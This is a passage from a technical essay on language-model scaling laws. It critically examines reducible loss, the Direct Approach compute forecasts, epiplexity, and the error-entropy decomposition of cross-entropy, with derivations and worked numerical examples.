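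| Learning rate, batch size and similar settings | It mostly stays the same | Lourie and colleagues; Mayilvahanan and colleagues |
| Architecture | It mostly stays the same | Lourie and colleagues; Mayilvahanan and colleagues |
| Tokenizer | It mostly stays the same, but loss per token is no longer comparable | Mayilvahanan and colleagues |
| Source of the pretraining data | It moves | Mayilvahanan and colleagues |
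| Length of training, when a probe or fine-tuning follows | One curve may not exist | Sagawa and Kojima |

The row on architecture has the weakest support. Du and colleagues note that they did not test designs very different from the standard transformer. Small gaps in task results, like those in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, would also be hard to see in a noisy plot, but they could decide which of two similar models is better.

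Even two generations of model from one company may not share a curve, since developers often revise their data.

### Does a lower loss cause capability?

Loss and capability might be correlated only because scale improves both. Comparing models of different sizes at the same loss partly tests this. If size improved performance other than by lowering the loss, larger models should outperform smaller ones at equal loss, but in Du and colleagues' plots the model with 32 billion parameters did not outperform the one with 1.5 billion. For prompted models trained on one corpus, the loss seems to account for most of scale's effect on capability.

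That does not mean the loss causes the performance. For example, changing the temperature changes the loss but not the model's top choices. Du and colleagues note that the loss on a correct answer is another way of writing its probability, so a lower loss on a task's answers and better performance on that task are the same fact. They give two reasons why the average loss on the training text may not follow the loss on the answers. A model predicts some documents better than others, and a task may resemble nothing in the training text. In the second case, success depends on how well the model generalizes, and model size could then matter separately from the loss.

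A more plausible explanation is that loss and capability both reflect what a model has learned so far. Models trained on the same text seem to learn things in a similar order, so two models with the same loss know roughly the same things, even if one reached that loss faster. A model trained on different text may have learned different things by the time it reaches the same loss, which is why changing the data shifts the curve relating loss to capability.

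This makes the total loss hard to beat as a predictor of capability among models trained on one corpus, at least on tasks where performance improves steadily. A component of the loss could rank models trained on different corpora more accurately than the loss on web text does. It would also help if the component changed steadily while the total loss was still above 2.2 and MMLU accuracy was at chance, because a developer could then anticipate the improvement in accuracy.

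## The unavoidable part of the loss and the part still to be learned

An obvious candidate for a better measure of capability is the reducible loss, the part of the loss that a better model could still remove. It equals the loss minus the entropy of the text, which no model can avoid.

### Subtracting the entropy

The split into entropy and KL divergence takes one step to derive. With true probabilities p and model probabilities q, the expected loss in a given context is −Σ p · ln q. Adding and subtracting Σ p · ln p gives

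−Σ p · ln q = −Σ p · ln p + Σ p · ln(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy H(P), and the second is the divergence KL(P‖Q). Averaging over all the contexts in a body of human text gives the same split for the whole loss:

L = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

The divergence, −Σ p · ln(q/p), can't be negative. For any positive x, ln x is at most x − 1, so Σ p · ln(q/p) is at most Σ q − Σ p, which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only if the model's probabilities match the true ones exactly.

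The reducible loss is therefore the natural first candidate for a capability measure. Subtracting the irreducible loss removes the offset that bends the loss curve, which might leave a pure power law. A reducible loss of zero also has a clear meaning, since nobody could distinguish such a model's output from human text.

But subtracting the same entropy from every model's loss leaves their order and any ties unchanged. The reducible loss can only help when the distance from zero matters, as in forecasting when models will come close to human text, or when comparing losses on different texts. A loss of 1.0 on computer code and 2.5 on poetry doesn't show that a model is better at code, because code may be more predictable.

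### An offset that nobody observes

Nobody knows the true probabilities of human text, so nobody can compute its entropy directly. Researchers usually estimate it by fitting a scaling law and reading off the offset E. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, Hoffmann and colleagues published

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here, E is 1.69 nats.

Besiroglu, Erdil and others refitted this law in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed the data from a published graph, reading each model's loss from the colour of its point to within about 0.01. After leaving out five models trained on very few tokens for their size, they had 240 data points and obtained

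L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann's team has confirmed that its fitting program stopped before reaching the best solution. Rounding the exponents for publication made the fit worse still.

The table applies four versions of the law to a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Constants | E | Predicted loss | Reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|
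| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 1.94 | 0.247 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 1.92 | 0.227 |
| *Chinchilla Scaling* | 1.817 | 1.97 | 0.157 |
| *Chinchilla Scaling*, with the five outliers | 1.89 | 2.01 | 0.125 |

The predicted losses differ by less than 5%, but the largest reducible part is about twice the smallest. The problem gets worse as models improve. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the main refit predicts a reducible loss of only 0.069 nats, while the standard error on E is 0.03.

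Despite this uncertainty, the law can still serve its main use, which is deciding how to divide compute between model size and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the law's advice on this is robust. The advice does not depend on E, because adding the same constant to every loss doesn't change which model has the lowest loss.

### Why the floor moves

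The floor also depends on how much earlier text the model can use. Suppose a novel mentions a character's surname once and then again 3,000 tokens later. Even a perfect model has to guess the name the second time if its context is only 2,000 tokens. A 4,000-token context includes the first mention, so the entropy at the second is lower.

An estimate of E made at one context length therefore doesn't apply at another. If the floor is 1.82 nats with short contexts and a model reaches 1.80 with long ones, subtracting the old floor gives a reducible loss of −0.02, which is impossible. The longer context has lowered the entropy of the text, so the old floor is too high.

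The fitted offset E may also be higher than the entropy at a given context length. If transformers trained in the usual way could never learn some pattern, however large they became, E would include the extra loss from missing it. Replacing the loss with error-entropy, which depends on the rank of the correct token, would still leave a floor.

### From reducible loss to human-level work

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, used the reducible loss to estimate how much compute would be enough for human-level AI. Their method, the Direct Approach, is based on the idea that a model is competent if nobody can distinguish its work from a competent human's.

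They start by treating the reducible loss as the divergence between human text and the model. They then imagine an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities and reads a text token by token, without knowing whether a human or the model wrote it. The judge starts undecided and stops on reaching some level of confidence γ, such as 90%. The evidence grows on average by the divergence at each token, so the expected number of tokens is about

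k = (2γ − 1) · ln(γ/(1 − γ)) / KL

At 90% confidence, the numerator is 1.76. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the published constants give about 7 tokens and the refit gives about 11.

Human judges need more text than that, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply k by a slowdown factor. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a later forecasting tool built on the method, took this factor from a staff poll whose median was 53.1. At that median, a human judge would need about 380 tokens with the published constants, or 600 with the refit.

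The last step is to choose a length of text over which a model that passed for human could do very valuable work. Epoch AI took scientific papers as its guide, with an average length of about 5,600 tokens. With a slowdown of 53.1, a model that passed for human over 5,600 tokens would need a reducible loss of only 0.0167 nats. The scaling law then gives the cheapest training run that reaches it:

- The published constants give about 2 × 10^31 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), compared with about 6 × 10^23 for Chinchilla.
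- The refit gives about 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP, or roughly 120 times less.

The target of 0.0167 nats is also smaller than the standard error of 0.03 on E in the refit, so subtracting the estimated floor from a model's loss could not confirm that the model had reached the target.

The slowdown factor matters even more. Under the published law, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute. Epoch AI assumed a distribution for the slowdown whose middle 70% ran from about 10 to 290, and this range alone changes the compute estimate by more than nine orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the factor with an experiment in which volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure of its source. They had not run it, and they say the method as a whole had not been tested empirically.

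A constant slowdown is also doubtful. Suppose a model is perfect except that it gives a probability of 1% to an absurd token that no human would write. This raises its loss by only 0.01 nats, so the formula predicts that a human judge would need about 9,300 tokens. But the model would write an absurd token about once in every 100, and any reader would notice. The loss measures how well the model predicts human text, but this judge reads text that the model wrote, so the evidence grows at the rate KL(Q‖P) instead of KL(P‖Q). The formula also assumes that the statistics of language stay the same throughout a text, which Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge is only an approximation.

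I find the step from indistinguishability to competence convincing only for the ideal judge. Any defect in the model's work would make it differ from competent human work, and the ideal judge would eventually find the difference. But a human judge who is 53 times slower could easily miss a subtle mistake in a proof. A model could pass for a scientist over the length of a paper and still write papers that are wrong.

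It also matters which text the model's output resembles. The scaling law is based on internet text, and a model doesn't need scientific ability to write something that passes for a typical web page. A commenter on Barnett's blog post about the method, *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, asked whether additional data that has little to do with science could keep lowering the overall loss without improving scientific ability.

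Barnett and Besiroglu present their result as an upper bound, because a model can be highly competent without writing like a human. In the post, Barnett gives a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP and a hard upper bound of about 10^40. He also says that the method will most likely be useless for forecasting. Epoch AI nevertheless used it in a forecasting tool, together with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, and obtained a median date of 2029 for AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. To turn the upper bound into an estimate, the tool multiplied the number of orders of magnitude above 10^25 FLOP by five sevenths, so a requirement of 10^32 became 10^30. Epoch AI cautions that the tool's outputs are not its overall view.

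### From excess loss to skills

The Direct Approach doesn't say which skills a model gains as its reducible loss falls. Arora and Goyal (2023) address this in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, where they call the reducible loss the excess cross-entropy.

Their theory treats a body of text as a collection of short pieces, each drawing on several basic skills, such as following a pronoun or doing simple arithmetic. Multiple-choice questions about each piece test whether the model has understood it. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on questions about pieces that use that skill.

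The argument depends mainly on the assumptions that the model's error rate on these questions closely follows its excess loss and that each piece combines skills at random. If both hold, a model's failures can't all come from a few skills, because each piece it fails involves several skills that also appear in many other pieces. As excess loss falls, the model must then improve at most skills.

In the theory, halving the excess loss also makes the model about as competent at pairs of skills as it previously was at single skills. This is plausible if failures are independent. A model that fails at one skill 10% of the time succeeds 90% of the time. If its failure rate drops to 5%, it succeeds at two skills together with probability 0.95 × 0.95, which is also about 90%. Training text contains only a small fraction of all possible combinations, so the theory would explain how a model can handle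 combinations it has never seen.

The theory assumes that excess loss tracks understanding and derives what would follow, but it doesn't test that assumption. It also assumes that skills are mixed at random, which is unrealistic. Calculus usually appears with algebra and rarely with recipes, so a model can fail most of the calculus in a corpus without failing much else.

### The gap between two models

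Taking the difference between two models' losses on the same text removes the need to estimate the floor, E, because it cancels out. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses this difference to argue that small developers will catch up with large ones.

They compare a leading developer, whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold each year, with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Both start with the same budget and benefit equally from cheaper hardware and better algorithms, which multiply the value of a dollar by 1.4 and 2.8 per year. With C as effective compute, the loss of each follows

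L = 1.7 + 1070 · C^(−0.155)

The gap first grows because the leader buys more compute, then shrinks because both losses approach the same floor. With these figures, it peaks at about 0.20 nats after 3.3 years and falls to 0.09 by year ten.

Whether this means that capabilities converge depends on how capability relates to loss. After ten years the meek model's reducible loss is about seven times the leader's, and that ratio keeps growing. By the reasoning of the Direct Approach, a judge would need about seven times as much text to recognize the leader's model as a machine as to recognize the meek one. By this measure the meek developer falls further behind, even though the difference between the two losses shrinks.

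Gundlach and colleagues use a different test, in which a judge reads human text and tries to decide which model predicts it better. With a 5% chance of error, the judge needs about 13 tokens at the peak of the gap and 30 after ten years. They point out that it would need fewer if the text required specialized knowledge.

They also fit an S-shaped curve relating loss to MMLU scores, and the gap in scores again grows and then shrinks. But they calculated each model's loss from its size and training data instead of measuring it, so the curve mostly shows that scores rise with scale. The fit also has a ceiling of 80%, the highest level in their data, and any two models approaching a ceiling will end up with similar scores.

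Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny difference in average loss may hide a large difference in ability. Elementary mathematics, for instance, makes up a small share of all tokens, but predicting those tokens well requires knowing the rules of arithmetic. They also doubt that the argument holds for models that learn from synthetic data or by trial and error, since these models no longer approach a fixed distribution of human text.

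### Epiplexity

The quantities so far describe how much a model still has to learn. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead ask how much there is to learn from a dataset with limited computation.

Imagine sending someone a dataset in two parts: a program that assigns probabilities to possible data, and the data itself, encoded with the help of those probabilities. A more elaborate program takes up more space but can make the second part shorter. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, Finzi and colleagues choose the one that minimizes the expected total length in bits:

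|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here X is the data, |P| is the length of the program, and E stands for an average, not the floor. For the best program, they call |P| the epiplexity of the data and the second term its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with limited time can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that learner.

A long string of coin flips has almost no epiplexity, because no program does much better than treating every flip as random. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 also has almost none, because a very short program describes it.

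A secure pseudorandom number generator shows why the time limit matters. Suppose it turns a secret starting value of 256 bits into a million bits of output. The true entropy is only 256 bits, since the starting value determines everything else. But the output looks random to an observer without the time to recover that value, so the time-bounded entropy is almost a million bits and the epiplexity is close to zero. If training text contained such strings, the lowest loss any practical model could reach would be higher than the entropy of the text. With ordinary data, Finzi and colleagues expect that an observer with a larger compute budget would find structure in some of what had looked random.

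### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks trained with different sizes and amounts of data. Their simpler estimate of the information a network has absorbed is the area between its loss curve and its final loss:

Σ (loss on each batch when the model first sees it − loss on that batch at the end of training)

Suppose a model trains on four billion tokens, and its average loss over each successive billion is 5.0, 3.0, 2.2 and 2.0 nats, with a final loss of 2.0. The area between the loss curve and the final loss is (3.0 + 1.0 + 0.2 + 0) × 1 billion, or 4.2 billion nats, which is about 760 megabytes. If the training text instead consists of copies of one software licence, and the loss drops from 5.0 to nearly zero after a million tokens, the final loss is much lower. But the area is only about 5 million nats,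 because there was little to learn.

Finzi and colleagues explain that this estimate isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, and the result need not be an upper bound on anything. The argument behind it also doesn't guarantee that the implied program runs within the time limit. Their more rigorous method trains a second network, the student, on text generated by saved copies of the first, the teacher. It adds up the divergence between teacher and student at each step, which gives the length of an actual code for the student. This method takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simple estimate. The simple estimate is usually several times larger, but both methods put similar datasets in much the same order.

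One experiment used cellular automata, in which a fixed rule repeatedly updates a row of cells that are each on or off. The models had to predict the row after 48 updates. Rule 15 produces simple repeating patterns, and the models learned it quickly, so time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. The models made no progress on rule 30, so time-bounded entropy was high and epiplexity was almost zero. With rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high. The three programs that generated the data are almost equally short, so the differences come from what a learner can find in the output.

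Another experiment used chess games, written either as the moves followed by the final position or as the position followed by the moves. The second order is harder because the model has to work out how the position could have arisen, and it led to both higher loss and higher epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues report that reordering data can improve performance on unfamiliar tasks even when it raises the training loss. They also report that epiplexity correlates with performance on such tasks more generally, and they use it to explain why training on text transfers more broadly than training on images.

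If these findings hold up, the shape of a loss curve contains information that the final loss does not. But epiplexity is a property of a dataset and a compute budget, so it is better suited to choosing training data than to comparing finished models. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity doesn't show whether the structure a model has learned is relevant to any particular task.

### Total structure and useful structure

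Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, argues that some explanations based on epiplexity confuse three things: the formal quantity, the practical estimate of it, and the structure that a given task requires. ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data.)

To separate them, Li built two artificial datasets. Each sequence had a long background section and a short ending with a yes-or-no question about two tokens. Dataset A had a highly regular background, but only 10% of its endings had meaningful answers, and the rest had random ones. Dataset B had a less regular background and meaningful answers in 95% of its endings. Li trained a small transformer on each dataset, froze it, and trained a small network on its output to answer the questions when the background changed.

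The practical estimate ranked A above B in all three runs, which differed only in their random starting point. But B led to higher accuracy in two of them, by 25 and 47 percentage points, and was less than one point worse in the third. When Li gave both datasets the same share of meaningful answers and kept the difference in background, the estimate still ranked A well above B, but the average accuracy gap shrank to under one point.

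The comparison is uneven because most of the answers in A were random and gave the second network nothing to learn. When Li repeated the test using only the meaningful examples, B did better in all three runs, but A then had only about a tenth as many examples as B.

A bigger problem is that Li did not use the estimate that Finzi and colleagues proposed. Li's score is essentially the lowest validation loss with its sign reversed, so any dataset that is easy to predict scores high. The software licences would score very high, although the area under their loss curve is tiny. The experiment is therefore evidence against using low loss to judge training data, and the area method might have ranked the two datasets differently.

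Li's general argument doesn't depend on this choice. A dataset can contain a lot of learnable structure that is irrelevant to a given task, and a score computed without reference to the task doesn't separate that structure from the useful kind.

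## Error-entropy: splitting the loss by the rank of the correct token

The reducible loss depends on a floor that nobody can observe. Researchers at Tsinghua University avoid this problem in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They use another exact split of the loss, with three terms that can all be computed from a model's probabilities. They claim that the first term, error-entropy, is the only one that follows a power law, and that it reflects a model's performance better than the other two.

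### Deriving the three terms

The split starts from the rank of each correct token, which is the number of tokens the model scored above it. Rank 0 means the correct token was the model's top choice.

Take a text and sort its tokens into groups of equal rank. Let p_e be the share of tokens with rank e. Let Q_e be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens in that group. (The geometric mean of m numbers is the m-th root of their product.) The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so the average loss within a group is −ln Q_e. The loss on the whole text is therefore

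L = −Σ p_e · ln Q_e

The shares p_e add up to one. The values Q_e usually don't, because they come from different contexts. Dividing each by their sum, C, gives values q_e = Q_e / C that do add up to one. Since ln Q_e = ln q_e + ln C, the loss becomes

L = −Σ p_e · ln q_e − ln C

The first term on the right is a cross-entropy between two distributions over ranks. It splits into an entropy and a KL divergence, just as the loss itself does:

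L = −Σ p_e · ln p_e + Σ p_e · ln(p_e / q_e) − ln C

The loss equals error-entropy plus self-alignment minus confidence. Error-entropy is the Shannon entropy of the correct tokens' ranks, so it is low when nearly all the correct tokens have one or a few ranks. Self-alignment is zero if the model's typical probability at each rank is proportional to how often the correct token has that rank. Confidence is ln C, and it is high when the model gives the correct tokens high probabilities for their ranks.

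In the blog post *Error Entropy*, Liang (2026) compares the split to a formula from statistical physics, treating each rank as a state with an energy. In this reading, q_e is the probability of a state and C is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Liang notes that the analogy is limited because a model can't distribute probability over ranks directly, since in each context it has only the text so far. It sets probabilities for tokens, and the rank frequencies are a by-product.

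### A worked example

Suppose a text has four tokens. For three of them, the model ranks the correct token first, with a probability of 0.9. For the fourth, it gives the correct token 0.4 and another token 0.5, so the correct token's rank is 1, counting from 0. The loss is 0.105 nats on each of the first three tokens and 0.916 on the fourth, which averages to 0.308 nats.

The correct token has rank 0 in 75% of cases and rank 1 in 25%, which gives an error-entropy of 0.562. The geometric means of the correct token's probability are 0.9 at rank 0 and 0.4 at rank 1. Their sum, C, is 1.3, so confidence is ln 1.3, or 0.262. Dividing each mean by C gives 0.692 and 0.308, which are close to 0.75 and 0.25, so self-alignment is only 0.008.

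Now suppose the probabilities of the correct tokens fall from 0.9 to 0.6 and from 0.4 to 0.3, but no ranks change.

| | Probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 | Probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Error-entropy | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| Self-alignment | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| Confidence | 0.262 | −0.105 |
| Loss | 0.308 | 0.684 |

The loss more than doubles while error-entropy stays the same. Raising the temperature has this kind of effect, so a developer could not use it to make a model look weak to a regulator who measured error-entropy.

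Because the formula subtracts confidence, error-entropy can be larger than the whole loss, so "shares" of the loss can be misleading. Error-entropy is the same in both columns, but it is 183% of the loss in the first and 82% in the second.

For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, error-entropy can't exceed the loss by more than 2.43 nats, because it can't exceed the loss by more than the confidence. A token of rank e can have a probability of at most 1/(e + 1), because e other tokens score higher. Over the whole vocabulary these limits add up to 11.4, and confidence can't exceed the natural logarithm of that sum, which is 2.43. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* concludes that confidence could become very large because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but the sum grows extremely slowly.

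### The terms during training

The researchers tracked the terms during the training of three Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and one billion parameters. An untrained model ranks tokens almost at random, so at first the ranks of the correct tokens were spread nearly evenly over the vocabulary and error-entropy was close to its maximum. Error-entropy then fell steadily, and self-alignment and confidence improved mainly after most of that fall. The researchers think training reduces error-entropy first because it is by far the largest term at the start.

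By the end of training, the model's typical probabilities at each rank almost matched the rank frequencies. The researchers conclude from this that a model bases its probabilities on how likely it is to make errors rather than on the true probabilities of language. They argue that different models would give the same probabilities if those probabilities described the one true distribution.

This conclusion doesn't follow. Two models can both approximate the true distribution and still differ, because neither approximation is perfect. The two interpretations also coincide for a perfect model. If one token follows a context 60% of the time and another follows it 40% of the time, a perfect model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The correct token then has rank 0 in 60% of cases and rank 1 in 40%, so the model's probabilities match the rank frequencies because they match the language.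 Low self-alignment is better understood as a coarse form of calibration.

### The scaling experiment

To test which terms scale, the researchers measured 32 finished models from families including GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, LLaMA and Qwen. Their nominal sizes range from 14 million to 72 billion parameters. The fits exclude embedding parameters, which makes the range 1.2 million to 70 billion. The conference version of the paper adds a 405-billion-parameter model.

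Every model processed the same 3,000 documents, 1,000 each from Wikipedia, the web text of C4, and the GitHub code in the Pile. For the loss and each of the three terms, the researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the quantity against the logarithm of model size. They judged each fit by R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. R² is 1 when all the points lie on the line.

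| Models | Text | Loss | Error-entropy | Self-alignment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Wikipedia | 0.973 | 0.975 | 0.944 | 0.298 |
| Qwen | C4 | 0.949 | 0.953 | 0.849 | 0.484 |
| Qwen | GitHub | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.946 | 0.137 |
| Pythia | Wikipedia | 0.945 | 0.977 | 0.019 | 0.812 |
| Pythia | C4 | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.308 | 0.837 |
| Pythia | GitHub | 0.706 | 0.733 | 0.076 | 0.697 |
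| GPT-2 | Wikipedia | 0.958 | 0.973 | 0.721 | 0.652 |
| GPT-2 | C4 | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.336 | 0.944 |
| GPT-2 | GitHub | 0.072 | 0.926 | 0.059 | 0.117 |
| All | Wikipedia | 0.842 | 0.863 | 0.355 | 0.020 |
| All | C4 | 0.870 | 0.901 | 0.219 | 0.049 |
| All | GitHub | 0.674 | 0.723 | 0.323 | 0.020 |

Over all the models, error-entropy fits a power law slightly better than the loss does on each of the three collections. On Wikipedia, for example, the fitted power law leaves unexplained 14% of the variation in error-entropy and 16% in the loss. Within single families, error-entropy fits better in seven of nine comparisons, and the loss fits better for Pythia and GPT-2 on C4. Most of these differences are tiny, and with only six Qwen models and eight Pythia models, one unusual model could reverse them. The large exception is GPT-2 on GitHub code, where the loss shows almost no trend with size and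 error-entropy shows a clear one.

A later measurement reduces the advantage further. In *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), an overlapping group of researchers also from Tsinghua, measured Pythia's loss on at least 500,000 tokens for every data point. A power law fitted the loss with an R² of 0.995 on GitHub code and 0.993 on Wikipedia, compared with 0.706 and 0.945 in the table. The two studies didn't use exactly the same models or documents, but the loss evidently can follow a power law very closely on these kinds of text, and the poorer fits may come from the sample. However, Yue and colleagues also found almost no trend in GPT-2's loss on GitHub, with an R² of 0.091.

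### Do the other two terms really not scale?

The results in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* are less clear-cut than its conference slides, which describe self-alignment and confidence as largely independent of scale. Within the Qwen family, self-alignment fits a power law nearly as well as the loss does on two of the three collections, and the paper says self-alignment tends to rise with model size. The power-law fit for confidence has an R² above 0.8 for Pythia on two collections and of 0.944 for GPT-2 on C4.

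The paper also gives two sets of values for confidence over all the models: 0.020, 0.049 and 0.020 in the table, and 0.100, 0.063 and 0.212 in the text. All six are low, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion that confidence shows no common power law.

A predictable term can still have a low R², though. A quantity that stays constant apart from a little noise is easy to forecast, but its R² is near zero because there is no trend to explain. Confidence has another problem, which is that it can be positive or negative and the researchers fitted the logarithm of its absolute value. Suppose four models, each ten times as large as the one before, have confidence −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. Confidence rises by exactly 0.1 each time, but the absolute values are 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15, so a line fitted to their logarithms has an R² of zero. Plots of confidence during training show values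 on both sides of zero, so this problem could have affected the actual fits.

The fits over all 32 models also mix the effect of size with other differences. GPT-2, OPT and Pythia have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, while Qwen's has about 152,000, so their per-token losses and ranks are not strictly comparable. The families also differ in what text they trained on and how much. OPT-1.3B and Pythia-1.4B have exactly the same number of parameters outside the embeddings, so a line based on size predicts the same value for both. The test documents came from training splits, and Pythia trained on the Pile, so it had probably seen some of the code before.

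### Why the loss slows down

The researchers use the split to explain why the loss of very large models falls more slowly than a pure power law predicts. They report that error-entropy accounts for 80 to 90% of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones. If only error-entropy follows a power law, the total loss should deviate from one as the other terms make up a larger share of it.

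The usual explanation is the irreducible loss, which adds a constant to the power law. If self-alignment and confidence stayed constant as models grew, the error-entropy explanation would also make the loss a power law plus a constant, the formula Hoffmann and colleagues already used. The constant is the entropy of the text under the first explanation and the difference between self-alignment and confidence under the second.

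Judging by size, entropy is a more likely source of the offset than self-alignment or confidence. The fits discussed earlier put the offset at about 1.7 to 1.8 nats, while self-alignment and confidence both stay within about 0.4 nats of zero in the plots of Pythia's training. Positive confidence also lowers the loss, so it can't contribute to a positive offset. The fits and the plots use different texts and tokenizers, but the gap between their values is large.

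More importantly, error-entropy has a floor too. If every context in a text has the 0.6 to 0.4 odds from the example above, a perfect model's error-entropy is 0.673 nats, which is the entropy of the text. Self-alignment and confidence are both zero, so all of the irreducible loss is in error-entropy, the term that supposedly follows a pure power law.

This also holds for other texts and for imperfect models. Given the context and the model's ranking (with no ties), the rank of the next token identifies the token, so the rank is as unpredictable as the token itself. Error-entropy pools the ranks from the whole text and ignores their contexts. Ignoring information can't lower entropy, so no model can have an error-entropy below the entropy of the text.

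Pooling can make the floor of error-entropy higher than the floor of the loss. Suppose there are two possible next tokens in every context, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in half the contexts and 0.6 and 0.4 in the other half. A perfect model has a loss of 0.499 nats. The correct token has rank 0 in 75% of cases and rank 1 in 25%, so the error-entropy is 0.562. The difference comes mostly from the confidence term, which is 0.066. Confidence is positive here only because some contexts are easier to predict than others.

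A pure power law falls towards zero, so it must eventually stop describing error-entropy. A high R² doesn't rule out that the error-entropy curve has already begun to bend away from a power law. For example, the invented loss curve used earlier to illustrate the offset bends towards its floor, but a straight line through the logarithms of its eight points has an R² of 0.986.

A fairer test would fit both the loss and error-entropy with and without an offset. Barkeshli and colleagues found that including an offset greatly improved their fits to Pythia's loss. If error-entropy needed no offset over a range of sizes where the loss clearly did, that would be evidence that it scales more simply. Comparing straight-line fits does not provide this evidence.

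### Does a lower error-entropy mean a better model?

Even a perfect scaling law would not show whether error-entropy measures anything about capability. The researchers point out that temperature doesn't affect ranks, and they argue that minimizing error-entropy forces the model to rank the correct token above incorrect ones.

Error-entropy can be zero even if the model's top choice is always wrong. Suppose a text is fully predictable and a model always ranks the correct token sixth. Every rank is then 5, counting from 0, so error-entropy is zero, the best possible value. A second model that ranks the correct token first half the time and second half the time has a worse error-entropy of 0.693. The loss does reflect the first model's failure, because a token in sixth place can have a probability of at most 1/6, which means a loss of at least 1.79 nats. In the three-term split, all of that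 loss falls under confidence.

Error-entropy depends on how concentrated the ranks are, not on which ranks they are. Suppose a model always ranks the correct token 0 or 1. If its top choice is right 25% of the time, error-entropy is 0.562. If the model improves to 50%, error-entropy rises to 0.693, but at 75% it falls back to 0.562.

In ordinary trained models, by contrast, the correct token is most often the top choice, so a lower error-entropy usually goes with better predictions. But error-entropy and accuracy can still disagree. A model that ranks the correct token first half the time and second the other half has an error-entropy of 0.693. Another model ranks the correct token first 60% of the time, and in the other cases the correct token is equally likely to have any rank from 2 to 11. Its error-entropy is 1.594, more than twice as high, yet it would do better on single tokens under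 greedy decoding, where the program always outputs the top choice.

Ignoring probabilities can also be a disadvantage. In the four-token example, the model gives its correct top choices a probability of either 0.9 or 0.6. This difference matters when tokens are sampled in proportion to their probabilities, especially if a task needs many correct tokens in a row. Whether ranks or probabilities matter more depends on how people generate text from the model.

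Error-entropy can also fall when a model learns only the format of the answers. Suppose a multiple-choice test has correct answers spread evenly over the letters A to D. An untrained model ranks the whole vocabulary at random, so with 50,257 tokens its error-entropy on the answer letters is about 10.8 nats. A model that has learned only that a letter comes next might always rank A first, then B, C and D, which gives an error-entropy of 1.39 nats. Both models get 25% on the test if it is scored by comparing only the four letters.

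*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* reports no benchmark results, so its claim about performance depends on the argument from rankings. Testing this claim directly would take little extra work, because anyone who measures a model's loss already has the probabilities needed to compute the ranks. As with any component of the loss, the test would have to compare models trained with different recipes but with about the same total loss, and check whether those with lower error-entropy score higher on related tasks.

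### Training without the reward for confidence

The first version of the paper suggests training on error-entropy directly, which developers might want to do if it were the part of the loss that mattered, but this is difficult. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. A very small change usually leaves every rank unchanged, so error-entropy doesn't indicate which direction is better.

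The conference version proposes a different objective, which ordinary training methods can optimize:

L + λ · confidence

The loss subtracts confidence, so the added term cancels some of the reward for being confident. At λ = 1 it cancels all of it, leaving error-entropy plus self-alignment. In the four-token example, this sum is 0.570 with the sharper probabilities and 0.579 with the flatter ones, while the ordinary loss is 0.308 and 0.684, respectively.

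The researchers have not tested this objective, and λ = 1 looks like a bad choice. A model that always ranks the correct token first and a model that always ranks it sixth both score zero, whatever probabilities they assign. The score also stays the same if every correct token's probability shrinks by the same factor and its rank doesn't change. With probabilities of 0.09 and 0.04 in place of 0.9 and 0.4, the four-token model would still score 0.570, but sampling from it would almost always produce wrong tokens.

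With a smaller λ, the loss still gives some reward for ranking the correct token higher. At λ = 0.5, a model that always ranks the correct token first and gives it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.053, while a model that always ranks it sixth has a loss of at least 0.896. Only an experiment could show whether training with this loss produces better models than training with the ordinary loss.

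### A scaling law for top-k accuracy

A simpler way to use ranks is to count how often the correct token is among the model's k highest-scoring tokens. This is top-k accuracy, which Yue and colleagues call relative-based probability. Top-1 accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's first choice is right. Top-k accuracy is measured on the same predictions as the loss but, unlike error-entropy, is not a component of it. A model that always ranks the correct token sixth rightly gets a top-1 accuracy of zero.

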